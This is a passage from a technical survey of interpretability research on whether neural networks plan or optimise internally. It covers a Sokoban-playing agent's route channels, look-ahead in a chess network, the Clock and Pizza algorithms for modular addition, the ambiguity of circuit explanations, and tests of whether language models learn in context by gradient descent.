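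The network builds routes with kernels, small arrays of weights that it applies at every square. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and its target is in column 7, so the box must move right from each of columns 2 to 6. The network builds this route roughly as follows.

1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets activate the "push right" channel at columns 2 and 6.
2. Extension kernels copy the activation one square forwards from the box and one square backwards from the target, to columns 3 and 5.
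3. On the next pass both ends reach column 4, and the route is complete.

Other kernels continue a route around a corner. Their weights are smaller, so routes run straight where possible. The channels receive negative values near walls. If there were a wall at column 4, its negative value would spread back along the route through the same extension kernels and erase the route, which would allow a detour.

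Taufeeque and colleagues tested this backtracking by making the negative values positive. In one large level, the planned route then went through a wall. Across 512 levels, they looked for squares where the plan had faded next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

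When two routes leave the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and only the stronger one persists. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes remained. This winner-takes-all mechanism appeared after about 19 million training steps, less than 1 per cent of the total. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

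Their account also explains why the network failed on larger boards. The original network cannot accept boards larger than 10 × 10 because its output stage has a fixed size, but the researchers had replaced that stage with a small probe. The network could then solve simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15, but no larger. It failed beyond that size because its activations faded as the routes grew longer, although the result alone might suggest that it had learned tricks suited to small boards. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 with no further training.

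### What the partial account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues say that they "partially reverse-engineer" the network, and they could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels. Their account is approximate even where it applies, because they simplified the analysis by setting aside one part of the memory. Fixing that part at its average value at the start of each step reduces the network's performance by about 21 per cent.

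The largest gap is that the mechanism above grows routes for single boxes and does not explain when the agent switches between them. To save steps, the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first. The order in which the boxes are moved is much of what makes Sokoban hard, because each push can open or block the way for another box.

The agent's choice of route is also partly unexplained. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan without improving it. The agent may use other heuristics that the researchers have not identified.

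### Whether the behavioural inference was right

Guez and colleagues concluded that their networks had learned an algorithm for approximate planning. Later researchers looked inside networks of the same design and found sequences of future moves that the networks build up, revise and act on. The conclusion was correct if that is what planning means.

The three criteria were not necessarily good tests. DRC(1,1) learned much less well from 10,000 levels, which counts against planning under the second criterion. Yet in the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found planned moves in a DRC(1,1) too, though these plans extended less far ahead. The plans improved with thinking time, and the agent paced. The criterion had measured how well the network plans, or perhaps just its capacity, rather than whether it plans.

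The ResNet may also plan, which complicates its comparison with the DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to read its future box moves almost as accurately as the DRC's, including moves 50 steps ahead. The ResNet computes these moves from scratch for every board, and they become more accurate from its early layers to its middle ones. This evidence comes from probes without interventions, so the ResNet may not use what the probes found. If it does, it is a planner too, and its score of 96 per cent does not show how well an agent can do without planning. The ResNet also cannot benefit from thinking time, so an agent can fail that test for reasons unrelated to whether it plans within a single move.

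The behavioural evidence therefore correctly suggested that the agent was planning, but could not rule out other explanations. Researchers distinguished planning from a collection of reactions to the current board by finding that the agent internally represented moves far in the future, and that overwriting these representations changed its course.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

A feed-forward network that plays chess provides firmer evidence that a single pass can use information about future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves for Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. Leela normally combines this network with a hand-written search, which they left out. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as one position in a sequence. They found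 that changing the activations on squares involved in the best future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's current move. Certain attention heads also carried information between the squares of later and earlier moves. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it in at least some positions, but not that it searches by comparing several lines of play and picking the best. Diogo Cruz re-examined the same network in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) and reported that information about moves up to seven ahead can affect its choice, that how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position, and that it takes more than one possible line into account. This is closer to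 search, though processing two lines is not the same as scoring each one by its outcome.

### Does the agent compare plans by an objective?

The 2025 study of the Sokoban network goes further than any of this work by claiming to settle whether "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimizer must run a search guided by an explicitly represented objective.

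There is a reasonable case that the network plans. It holds several partial routes at once, strengthens some, weakens those that hit obstacles, and keeps the strongest. These routes are also courses of action in a world, unlike the regression weights that some transformers appear to improve by gradient descent. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the activation of a path channel as something like a value, an estimate of how good it is to push a box in a given direction from a given square.

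The researchers note that these values are odd. In their version of the game each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the activations do not reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because it builds routes one square at a time, so a short one connects first. To test whether length or connecting first decides the choice, the researchers set the network's memory to contain most of two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it connected. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one.

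A system that scored completed routes by their reward would have chosen the route of 7 squares in both cases, since six extra pushes lower the reward by 0.6. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network has learned the objective of finding a valid route as soon as possible, which differs harmlessly from the reward. But one can describe any process that stops at its first success as having that objective. The experiment fits equally well with a network that has no objective for routes, only a race between growing chains of activation.

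The 2024 study was more cautious. It concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, which it defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The researchers could not find a value for each plan in the activations, and the thinking time a level required had little relation to the number of positions a standard search program had to examine. The network does output an estimate of its future reward, because training requires one, but it probably calculates this by counting the squares on the planned path. If so, the estimate only summarises the chosen plan and is not used to choose it.

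The later discovery of competing routes partly answers this objection, since the network does generate alternatives and select among them. There is still little evidence that it evaluates their outcomes. A negative value at a wall marks a push as impossible, which is a kind of prediction, but only about one square. Nobody has identified a quantity that measures whether a whole plan would leave all four boxes on targets, which the agent needs to know before an irreversible push.

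The agent is thus a planner by Bush and colleagues' definition, if pruning blocked routes counts as evaluation. It is a mesa-optimiser only if the strength of a route's activation counts as an explicitly represented objective. That seems a generous reading, because the strength depends on how the route grew as well as where it leads. Most interventions so far have overwritten the agent's plan. A better test of the objective would overwrite what the network treats as a target and leave the routes alone. If the agent then rebuilt its plans for all the boxes around the false target, including the order of pushes, its behaviour would be much harder to explain without a goal represented separately from the routes.

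## Modular addition: networks that generalise fully by different algorithms

In modular addition, a + b modulo P is the remainder after dividing a + b by P. A clock face works this way with P = 12, so four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. With P = 113 there are only 12,769 input pairs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. A network that gets every pair right has generalised completely, so there is no unusual input, like the maze with a loop, on which two methods could give different answers.

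### Grokking

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these pairs. Its accuracy soon reached 100 per cent on the training pairs but stayed low on the held-out pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues had described this delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking.

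Harwood's argument from size cannot rule out a lookup table here, because the network has more than 200,000 weights, more than enough to store all the answers. But it never received the answers to 70 per cent of the pairs. Reusing memorised answers with the numbers swapped, such as 3 + 8 for 8 + 3, would cover only about 30 per cent of these held-out pairs, so the final network must have learned something about addition.

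### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two inputs using the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

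and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. In the sum 8 + 6, 8 is at 240 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 is at 180 degrees, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

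With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

The evidence for this algorithm comes from the network's weights and activations. Nanda and colleagues identified ten directions in the activations, two for each frequency, from which the output layer calculates the scores. The cosine or sine of w(a + b) accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the activations along each direction. The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the calculation and measured the loss, which is lower for better predictions.

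| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the scores with the formula | 0.00000005 |

Giving every answer the same probability would result in a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing everything else slightly improves its performance. These results are much stronger evidence than a successful probe would be.

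The same interventions showed how the network changed before its accuracy jumped. It memorised for the first 1,400 epochs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, removing the five frequencies from its scores increasingly hurt its performance on the training pairs, so the network was coming to rely on the circles even though its performance on held-out pairs had barely changed. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

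A researcher who tested only the outputs at 9,000 epochs would have concluded that the network had merely memorised, although most of the general algorithm was already in place. The Markov-chain networks that generalised and later drifted back to memorisation could lead to the opposite mistake.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found, using P = 59, that a small change to the architecture led to a different algorithm with the same perfect accuracy. The Clock is their name for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because the weight it puts on one number's position can depend on the other number. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained another transformer with uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever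 the inputs are.

This network also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is the midpoint of the straight line between them, which usually lies inside the circle. For 8 + 6 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is at 210 degrees, halfway between 240 and 180. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, one full turn plus 60, so the answer is again 2.

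The midpoint for 1 + 1, which has the same answer, is at 30 degrees, directly opposite 210. Doubling sends both angles to 60 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the procedure the Pizza.

Doubling an angle t does not require multiplying the inputs, because

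|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and the network's neurons can easily compute absolute values. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so two neurons that receive x and −x together give |x|. The trained network used a more complicated version of this approximation. The resulting score for an answer c is roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If the two numbers are far apart on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so all the scores are small. The table gives the score of the correct answer for four pairs that add up to 2 on a 12-hour clock.

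| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 7 and 1, which add up to 8, is also the centre, so one circle is not enough to tell the two sums apart. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the most distant pairs still have a factor of only about 0.03. The network gets these pairs right by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

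### Measurements that tell them apart

Because both networks answer every pair correctly, Zhong and colleagues looked at the networks' confidence in the correct answers. They also cut each network down to one circle, so that the other circles could not compensate for its errors. With one circle, the uniform-attention network got 32.8 per cent of the pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent. The standard network's accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference, and it reached 100 per cent with three.

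On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the uniform-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock might have accepted 75 per cent as a fair match with some noise.

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measurements that work on a complete network. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is low if the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the representations of a and b. The Pizza uses only the average of the two representations, so a small change to either has the same effect, and the measure is close to 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing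 a depends on b.

| Measurement | Uniform attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |

To move gradually between the two architectures, they mixed the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × uniform attention

The networks learned the Pizza when α was low and the Clock when it was high, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a higher α to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the other layers more capable but improves attention little, because attention weights remain single numbers.

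Many networks did neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and some of these also had perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later work. These figures suggest that the circle depends on the architecture and training settings, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

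### Whether the two algorithms really differ

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with learned attention and networks with uniform attention run the same algorithm. If attention completed the Clock's multiplication, the values that the next layer receives should lie on a circle, at the angle of the sum. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, the researchers found that these values filled a disc under both kinds of attention, as in the Pizza. They also trained 703 more networks of each design and found that the pairs of inputs to which neurons responded most strongly were very similar across the two designs. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice.

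*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, gives a more abstract description that covers both. Each group of neurons that shares a frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. With frequency 15 and P = 59, for example, the numbers are about 59/15, or nearly 4, apart. Groups with other frequencies give different sets, and only one number fits them all. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions.

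The disc is good evidence that attention doesn't do all the multiplication, but the differences in the outputs remain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured gradient symmetricity. The results for the two kinds of attention were 0.78 apart, while those for the least similar designs were 1.35 apart. The two kinds of attention were only 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance.

The scores in Nanda and colleagues' network also count against a pure Pizza. If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula could explain at most 8/π², or about 81 per cent, of the variation in its scores, but in their network it explained 95 per cent. Both descriptions may be right at different levels of detail, with a shared general plan carried out in different ways. Accuracy on held-out pairs could not have settled the dispute.

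### Fixed formulas and the definition of an optimiser

Both procedures end by scoring every possible answer and choosing the one with the highest score. Every network that classifies inputs does this, and Hubinger and colleagues did not count ordinary image classifiers as optimisers, although this step resembles their definition of one. The network calculates the sum's position on the circle by a fixed formula, then compares it with each candidate answer c only to identify which answer that position represents. It doesn't try out answers or improve on an earlier one.

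A network can therefore answer every possible input correctly without doing any search, after seeing fewer than a third of them. Complete generalisation rules out memorisation in this case, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network runs. Researchers had to examine the network's internals to identify the algorithm, as they did for the two mechanisms that predict Markov chains equally well.

### How many explanations fit one small network

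Examining a network's internals may also leave more than one explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to list and check every possible explanation of each. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

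They tested the two usual ways of explaining a network. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then interpret its parts. In the XOR network, 85 different circuits gave the right output every time. The researchers then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. They found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

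The other way is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for its intermediate values in the network. The test is an interchange intervention, in which a researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose the network computes XOR as "A or B, but not both". On the inputs 0 and 0, the value of "A or B" is 0. If the researcher replaces the activations that supposedly hold this value with those from the inputs 0 and 1, the output should change from 0 to 1. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found that 159 mappings from algorithm to neurons passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

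As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

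Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where the network carries out the same algorithm. Some of the explanations they found may therefore describe redundant copies of one algorithm, which matter less to someone who wants to know what kind of algorithm a network runs. They also considered only explanations made of logic gates. Their results show that more than one such explanation can pass the usual tests, but not that an explanation describing a search and one describing a fixed formula would pass equally often.

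### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more general problem with interchange interventions. An algorithm's intermediate value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually train a map that rearranges the activations until the value is in one place. They then swap the value and reverse the map to recover the network's own activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily complex map can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it.

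The proof has further assumptions, mainly that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it. Under these conditions, the map can recover the input from the activations, compute whatever value the algorithm needs, and, after the swap, choose activations that make the network give the required output, even if the network itself never computed that value.

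In experiments this happened even with networks that could not do the task. In one task, the network was given two pairs of number lists and had to decide whether the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. On a small untrained network with three layers, a complex map passed over 80 per cent of the interchange tests, where chance would give about 50 per cent. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom found a book, and Tom gave it to" with the right name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters for a simple algorithm based on the order of the names. Complex maps passed 100 per cent of the tests on untrained models of every size.

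Powerful probes have the same problem. Interventions were meant to solve it, but an intervention that relies on a powerful map can add the missing calculation to the network.

### Ways to narrow down the explanations

The simplest remedy is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps that rotate or reflect the activations, they came close to a perfect score on the sentence task only in the fully trained model, and the score rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. This restriction suits the modular addition networks well because their cosines and sines lie along simple directions. But other networks may store some information in a nonlinear form, which a linear map would miss. The restriction also rules out few of the many explanations of XOR, because the circuit interpretations already assign each gate to a single neuron.

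Another remedy is to test an explanation on inputs that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on one set of names, and it failed on another. The proof guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher could learn one that works on new inputs. XOR has just four inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so few can be held out for this test. In modular addition, the Pizza formula predicted which pairs a network with one circle would get wrong, and a researcher could have derived that prediction before running the test.

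Choosing the simplest explanation is of limited help, because many of the XOR explanations are about equally simple. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. They also consider accepting any explanation that can be used to predict and control the network, even if it is not unique. Such an explanation may be enough for correcting an error, but it does not establish whether the network contains an optimiser.

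Researchers can also check their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. Tracr, for example, compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. A sound method should find that program in the network and reject other programs that give the same outputs. Researchers can also run the method on untrained networks, where it should not find the algorithm. The complex maps fail this second check because they find the algorithm almost as often when the network cannot do the task as when it can, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is close to 1.

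Trained networks may contain remnants of memorised answers or circles that they barely use. Compiled networks are tidier, so a method that works on them may still fail on trained ones. For claims about optimisers, the most useful check would be to test the method on two networks that give the same answers, one by searching and one by using a formula. Linear regression comes close to providing such a pair, with the layers that von Oswald and colleagues built to take gradient steps and the network that Hagiwara built to divide. If a method cannot distinguish these two, its results give no reason to call an unfamiliar network an optimiser.

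## Pretrained language models that learn from examples in the prompt

The researchers who trained networks on mazes, Markov chains or modular addition chose the training data themselves, so they knew which test problems were new. Researchers can rarely know this for large language models. In pretraining, developers train these models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and they often don't disclose which text they used. A pretrained model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given several film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", it usually marks the next one correctly, although nobody trained it specifically to learn from examples.

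This is in-context learning in the functional sense, but it is much harder to infer that the model did not memorise. The web is full of film reviews with ratings, and published test sets end up there too. Researchers call a test contaminated if its contents were in the training data. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, cite a report that found contamination levels of 1 to 45 per cent across widely used benchmarks, and evidence that models do surprisingly well on datasets released before their training data was collected. Searching the training data for exact copies of a test is not enough, because similar text can also help the model.

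Factors other than contamination can also lead researchers to misjudge a language model. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised models for data such as tables, graphs and time series. Where direct tests existed, Rezaee traced apparent parity with specialised models to contamination, unequal information, or computation outside the language model. For example, removing the language model from three widely cited time-series forecasting systems left the forecasts as good or better. Anyone who inferred from the original forecasts that the language model could analyse time series would have credited the wrong component.

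### The claim that GPT models run gradient descent

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) argued that a GPT model in effect fine-tunes itself as it reads the examples, where fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Like von Oswald and colleagues, Dai and colleagues started from the similarity between linear attention and a gradient step, but they claimed that attention to the examples acts like an update to the language model's own weights, although the stored weights stay fixed. In the regression networks, gradient descent instead improved a small linear model that existed only in the activations.

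The algebra alone cannot establish this, because without the softmax, attention to the examples always has the form of an added weight matrix, whatever the network has learned. Dai and colleagues call the vectors that make up this matrix "meta-gradients", but the derivation does not require them to reduce an error.

They therefore also tested the claim on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text classification datasets. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt, then separately fine-tuned the model on the same examples, in the same order, with one step per example. The fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce the attention keys and values. They compared the two results with each other and with the original model's behaviour without examples.

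| What they compared | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers fixed by fine-tuning that the prompt also fixed | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Direction of the change in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Attention within the query text | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Ranking of the example tokens by attention | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

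The middle two rows are cosines, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A cosine of 0.186 is an angle of about 79 degrees, so the two changes were closer to unrelated than to identical. The last row is a rank correlation, which has a similar scale.

A high score was likely in the first row, so that result is less impressive than it looks. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model was wrong on 29.5 per cent without examples and on 7.3 per cent with them, so the examples must have corrected at least three-quarters of the original errors. Any equally accurate method would score well on this measure, whether or not it had anything to do with gradient descent. The fine-tuned model got only 73.9 per cent of these reviews right, against 92.7 per cent with the examples in the prompt. This large gap counts against the claim that the two procedures are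 essentially the same.

Dai and colleagues also redesigned attention by analogy with momentum, which speeds up gradient descent by averaging past gradients. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. But the change also gives more weight to recent tokens, which they note can itself help language models. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about how ordinary attention works.

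### The same scores from untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, 2023) repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and added a model with random weights as a baseline, which Dai and colleagues had not done. This untrained model cannot learn from examples, so any similarity it shows to fine-tuning cannot come from a learned optimiser.

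For changes in the attention outputs, the trained model's scores average 0.086 over the five datasets in this comparison and the untrained model's average 0.088, so the likelihood ratio of such a score is close to 1. The result for changes in the attention maps is less clear. The trained model averages 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, but about three-quarters of that difference comes from a single dataset.

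Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in how the original study measured changes in the attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output vector to length one before subtracting the original. Suppose the original vector is (1, 0, 0), and two unrelated procedures change it to (1, 1.73, 0) and (1, 0, 1.73). The changes are at right angles, so their cosine should be 0. After rescaling, the new vectors are (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). Both now appear to have moved by −0.5 in the first coordinate, which raises the cosine of the two changes to 0.25, higher than either average in the original study. Without the rescaling, the average score in the repeated experiment fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

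The claim also has a structural problem. In fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on the error at the output, and therefore on all the later layers, but in a single pass through the network an early layer cannot use what later layers will compute. Deutch and colleagues tried a variant of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. This raised the corrected score for attention outputs to 0.167 and raised the score for changes in attention maps. They warn that the scores are still low and that the improvement may have an irrelevant cause, such as larger updates.

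These results remove most of the evidence for the claim but do not quite refute it. The measures assume that every layer performs a gradient step on the model itself, so they would not detect a few layers performing gradient descent on something smaller.

### Changing the order of the examples

Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from all the examples together, so their order makes no difference. With the points (1, 2) and (2, 5), a starting slope of 0 and a step size of 0.1, a full-batch step gives a slope of 0.1 × (2 + 10) = 1.2 in either order. If gradient descent instead takes a separate step for each point, the slope ends at 1.12 when (1, 2) comes first and at 1.10 when (2, 5) comes first.

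Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, used this difference as a test. They gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the same eight labelled news articles in ten orders. The model's output probabilities changed with the order, so it was not running full-batch gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues reply that Dai and colleagues had taken the examples one at a time, which makes gradient descent sensitive to order too. Shen and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply by fine-tuning the model with two variants of gradient descent, SGD and Adam. The in-context predictions were still considerably more sensitive to order than the predictions after either kind of fine-tuning.

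The test also rules out LLaMA-7B computing least squares or nearest neighbours exactly, because both methods, like gradient descent, ignore the order of the examples. However, it could have been approximating any of the three badly. Each position in a model of this kind can use only earlier positions, so the first example has less context than the last, and an imperfect version of an order-independent method could easily depend on order.

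Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning and after fine-tuning. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. This is weaker evidence of a difference between in-context learning and gradient descent than it appears, because most pairs of models fine-tuned with different settings also had little overlap.

Shen and colleagues also object that the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would make over 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices zero at LLaMA's size, whereas LLaMA's actual matrices are far less sparse. But rotating the coordinates of the activations can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one that does the same job, so the comparison cannot exclude gradient descent. A broader objection, based on the training data, is more persuasive. The regression networks trained only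 on sequences of examples from one family of tasks, whereas language models train on ordinary text, so a proof that training produces gradient steps in the first case is weak evidence about the second. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis.

### Recognising a task and learning one

The similarity measures did not test whether the model learns the task from the examples at all. The model may only use the reviews in the prompt to recognise that the task is to judge sentiment, which it already knows how to do. Researchers call this task recognition, the language-model version of task identification. In task learning, the model acquires a relation between inputs and labels that it did not already have.

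Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, showed theoretically how recognition could explain this ability. They assumed that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden tasks, and proved that under mild conditions a model can then handle those tasks efficiently from examples in its prompt. In their analysis, the model identifies the task more than it learns it. The 2-Mem strategy for Markov chains also works by identifying the task.

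Changing the labels in the prompt separates the two possibilities.

| Labels in the prompt | If the model only recognises the task | If the model only learns from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct answers | Correct answers |
| Random | Correct answers | Guesses |
| Flipped | Correct answers | Flipped answers |
| Arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar" | Guesses | Correct use of the new labels |

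In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, using 12 models, including GPT-3, and 26 datasets. With 16 examples in the prompt, this usually lowered performance by no more than about 5 percentage points. A classifier that learned only from these labels would have performed at chance. The examples evidently helped mainly in other ways, such as by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed.

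The finding is compatible with language models being able to learn from labels. Random labels contain no consistent rule, so a model that can both recognise a task and learn from labels may fall back on what it knows. Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* by flipping the labels, so that every positive review was marked negative. They used seven datasets and models from the GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM families. Small models largely ignored the flipped labels. The largest models followed them, which a model that only recognised the task would not have done. On tasks with two classes, their accuracy against the original labels fell well below 50 per cent.

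Following flipped labels still requires very little learning, because the model could recognise sentiment as usual and then swap the two answers. Wei and colleagues therefore also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". Larger models again did better, but they could have classified the sentiment first and then learned which word stood for which class. In a separate test, sufficiently large models could also classify lists of numbers according to a hidden linear rule, a task with no familiar categories to rename.

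*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan et al., 2023) measured recognition and learning separately in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. It used random labels to measure recognition, and abstract labels such as numbers, letters and symbols to measure learning. Recognition alone gave results well above chance, but only learning improved with larger models and more examples. This helps reconcile the earlier results, since a small model, or one given only a few examples, would have to rely mostly on recognition.

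Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) likewise found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt and that models can learn truly novel tasks. But the models had trouble fully overcoming preferences from pretraining, and they did not weight all the information in the prompt equally. A Bayesian learner with a strong prior would have such preferences, unlike least squares or nearest neighbours, but enough consistent examples should eventually outweigh the prior.

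Several studies from 2023 onwards suggest that a language model compresses the examples into a single vector, called a task vector or function vector, which then steers it to perform the task. Niu and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that the attention heads that build these vectors matter more for in-context learning than induction heads do. The vector-building heads seem to start as induction heads and change as pretraining continues. Finding such a vector does not show whether the model recognised the task or learned it, because the vector could identify a task the model already knows or describe a rule it has just worked out. The pooling circuit in the Markov-chain networks was ambiguous in the same way.

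### Patterns made of random tokens

Niu and colleagues built tasks from randomly chosen tokens to rule out contamination, since the tokens almost certainly do not appear in the same order in the training data. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 1 to 8 billion.

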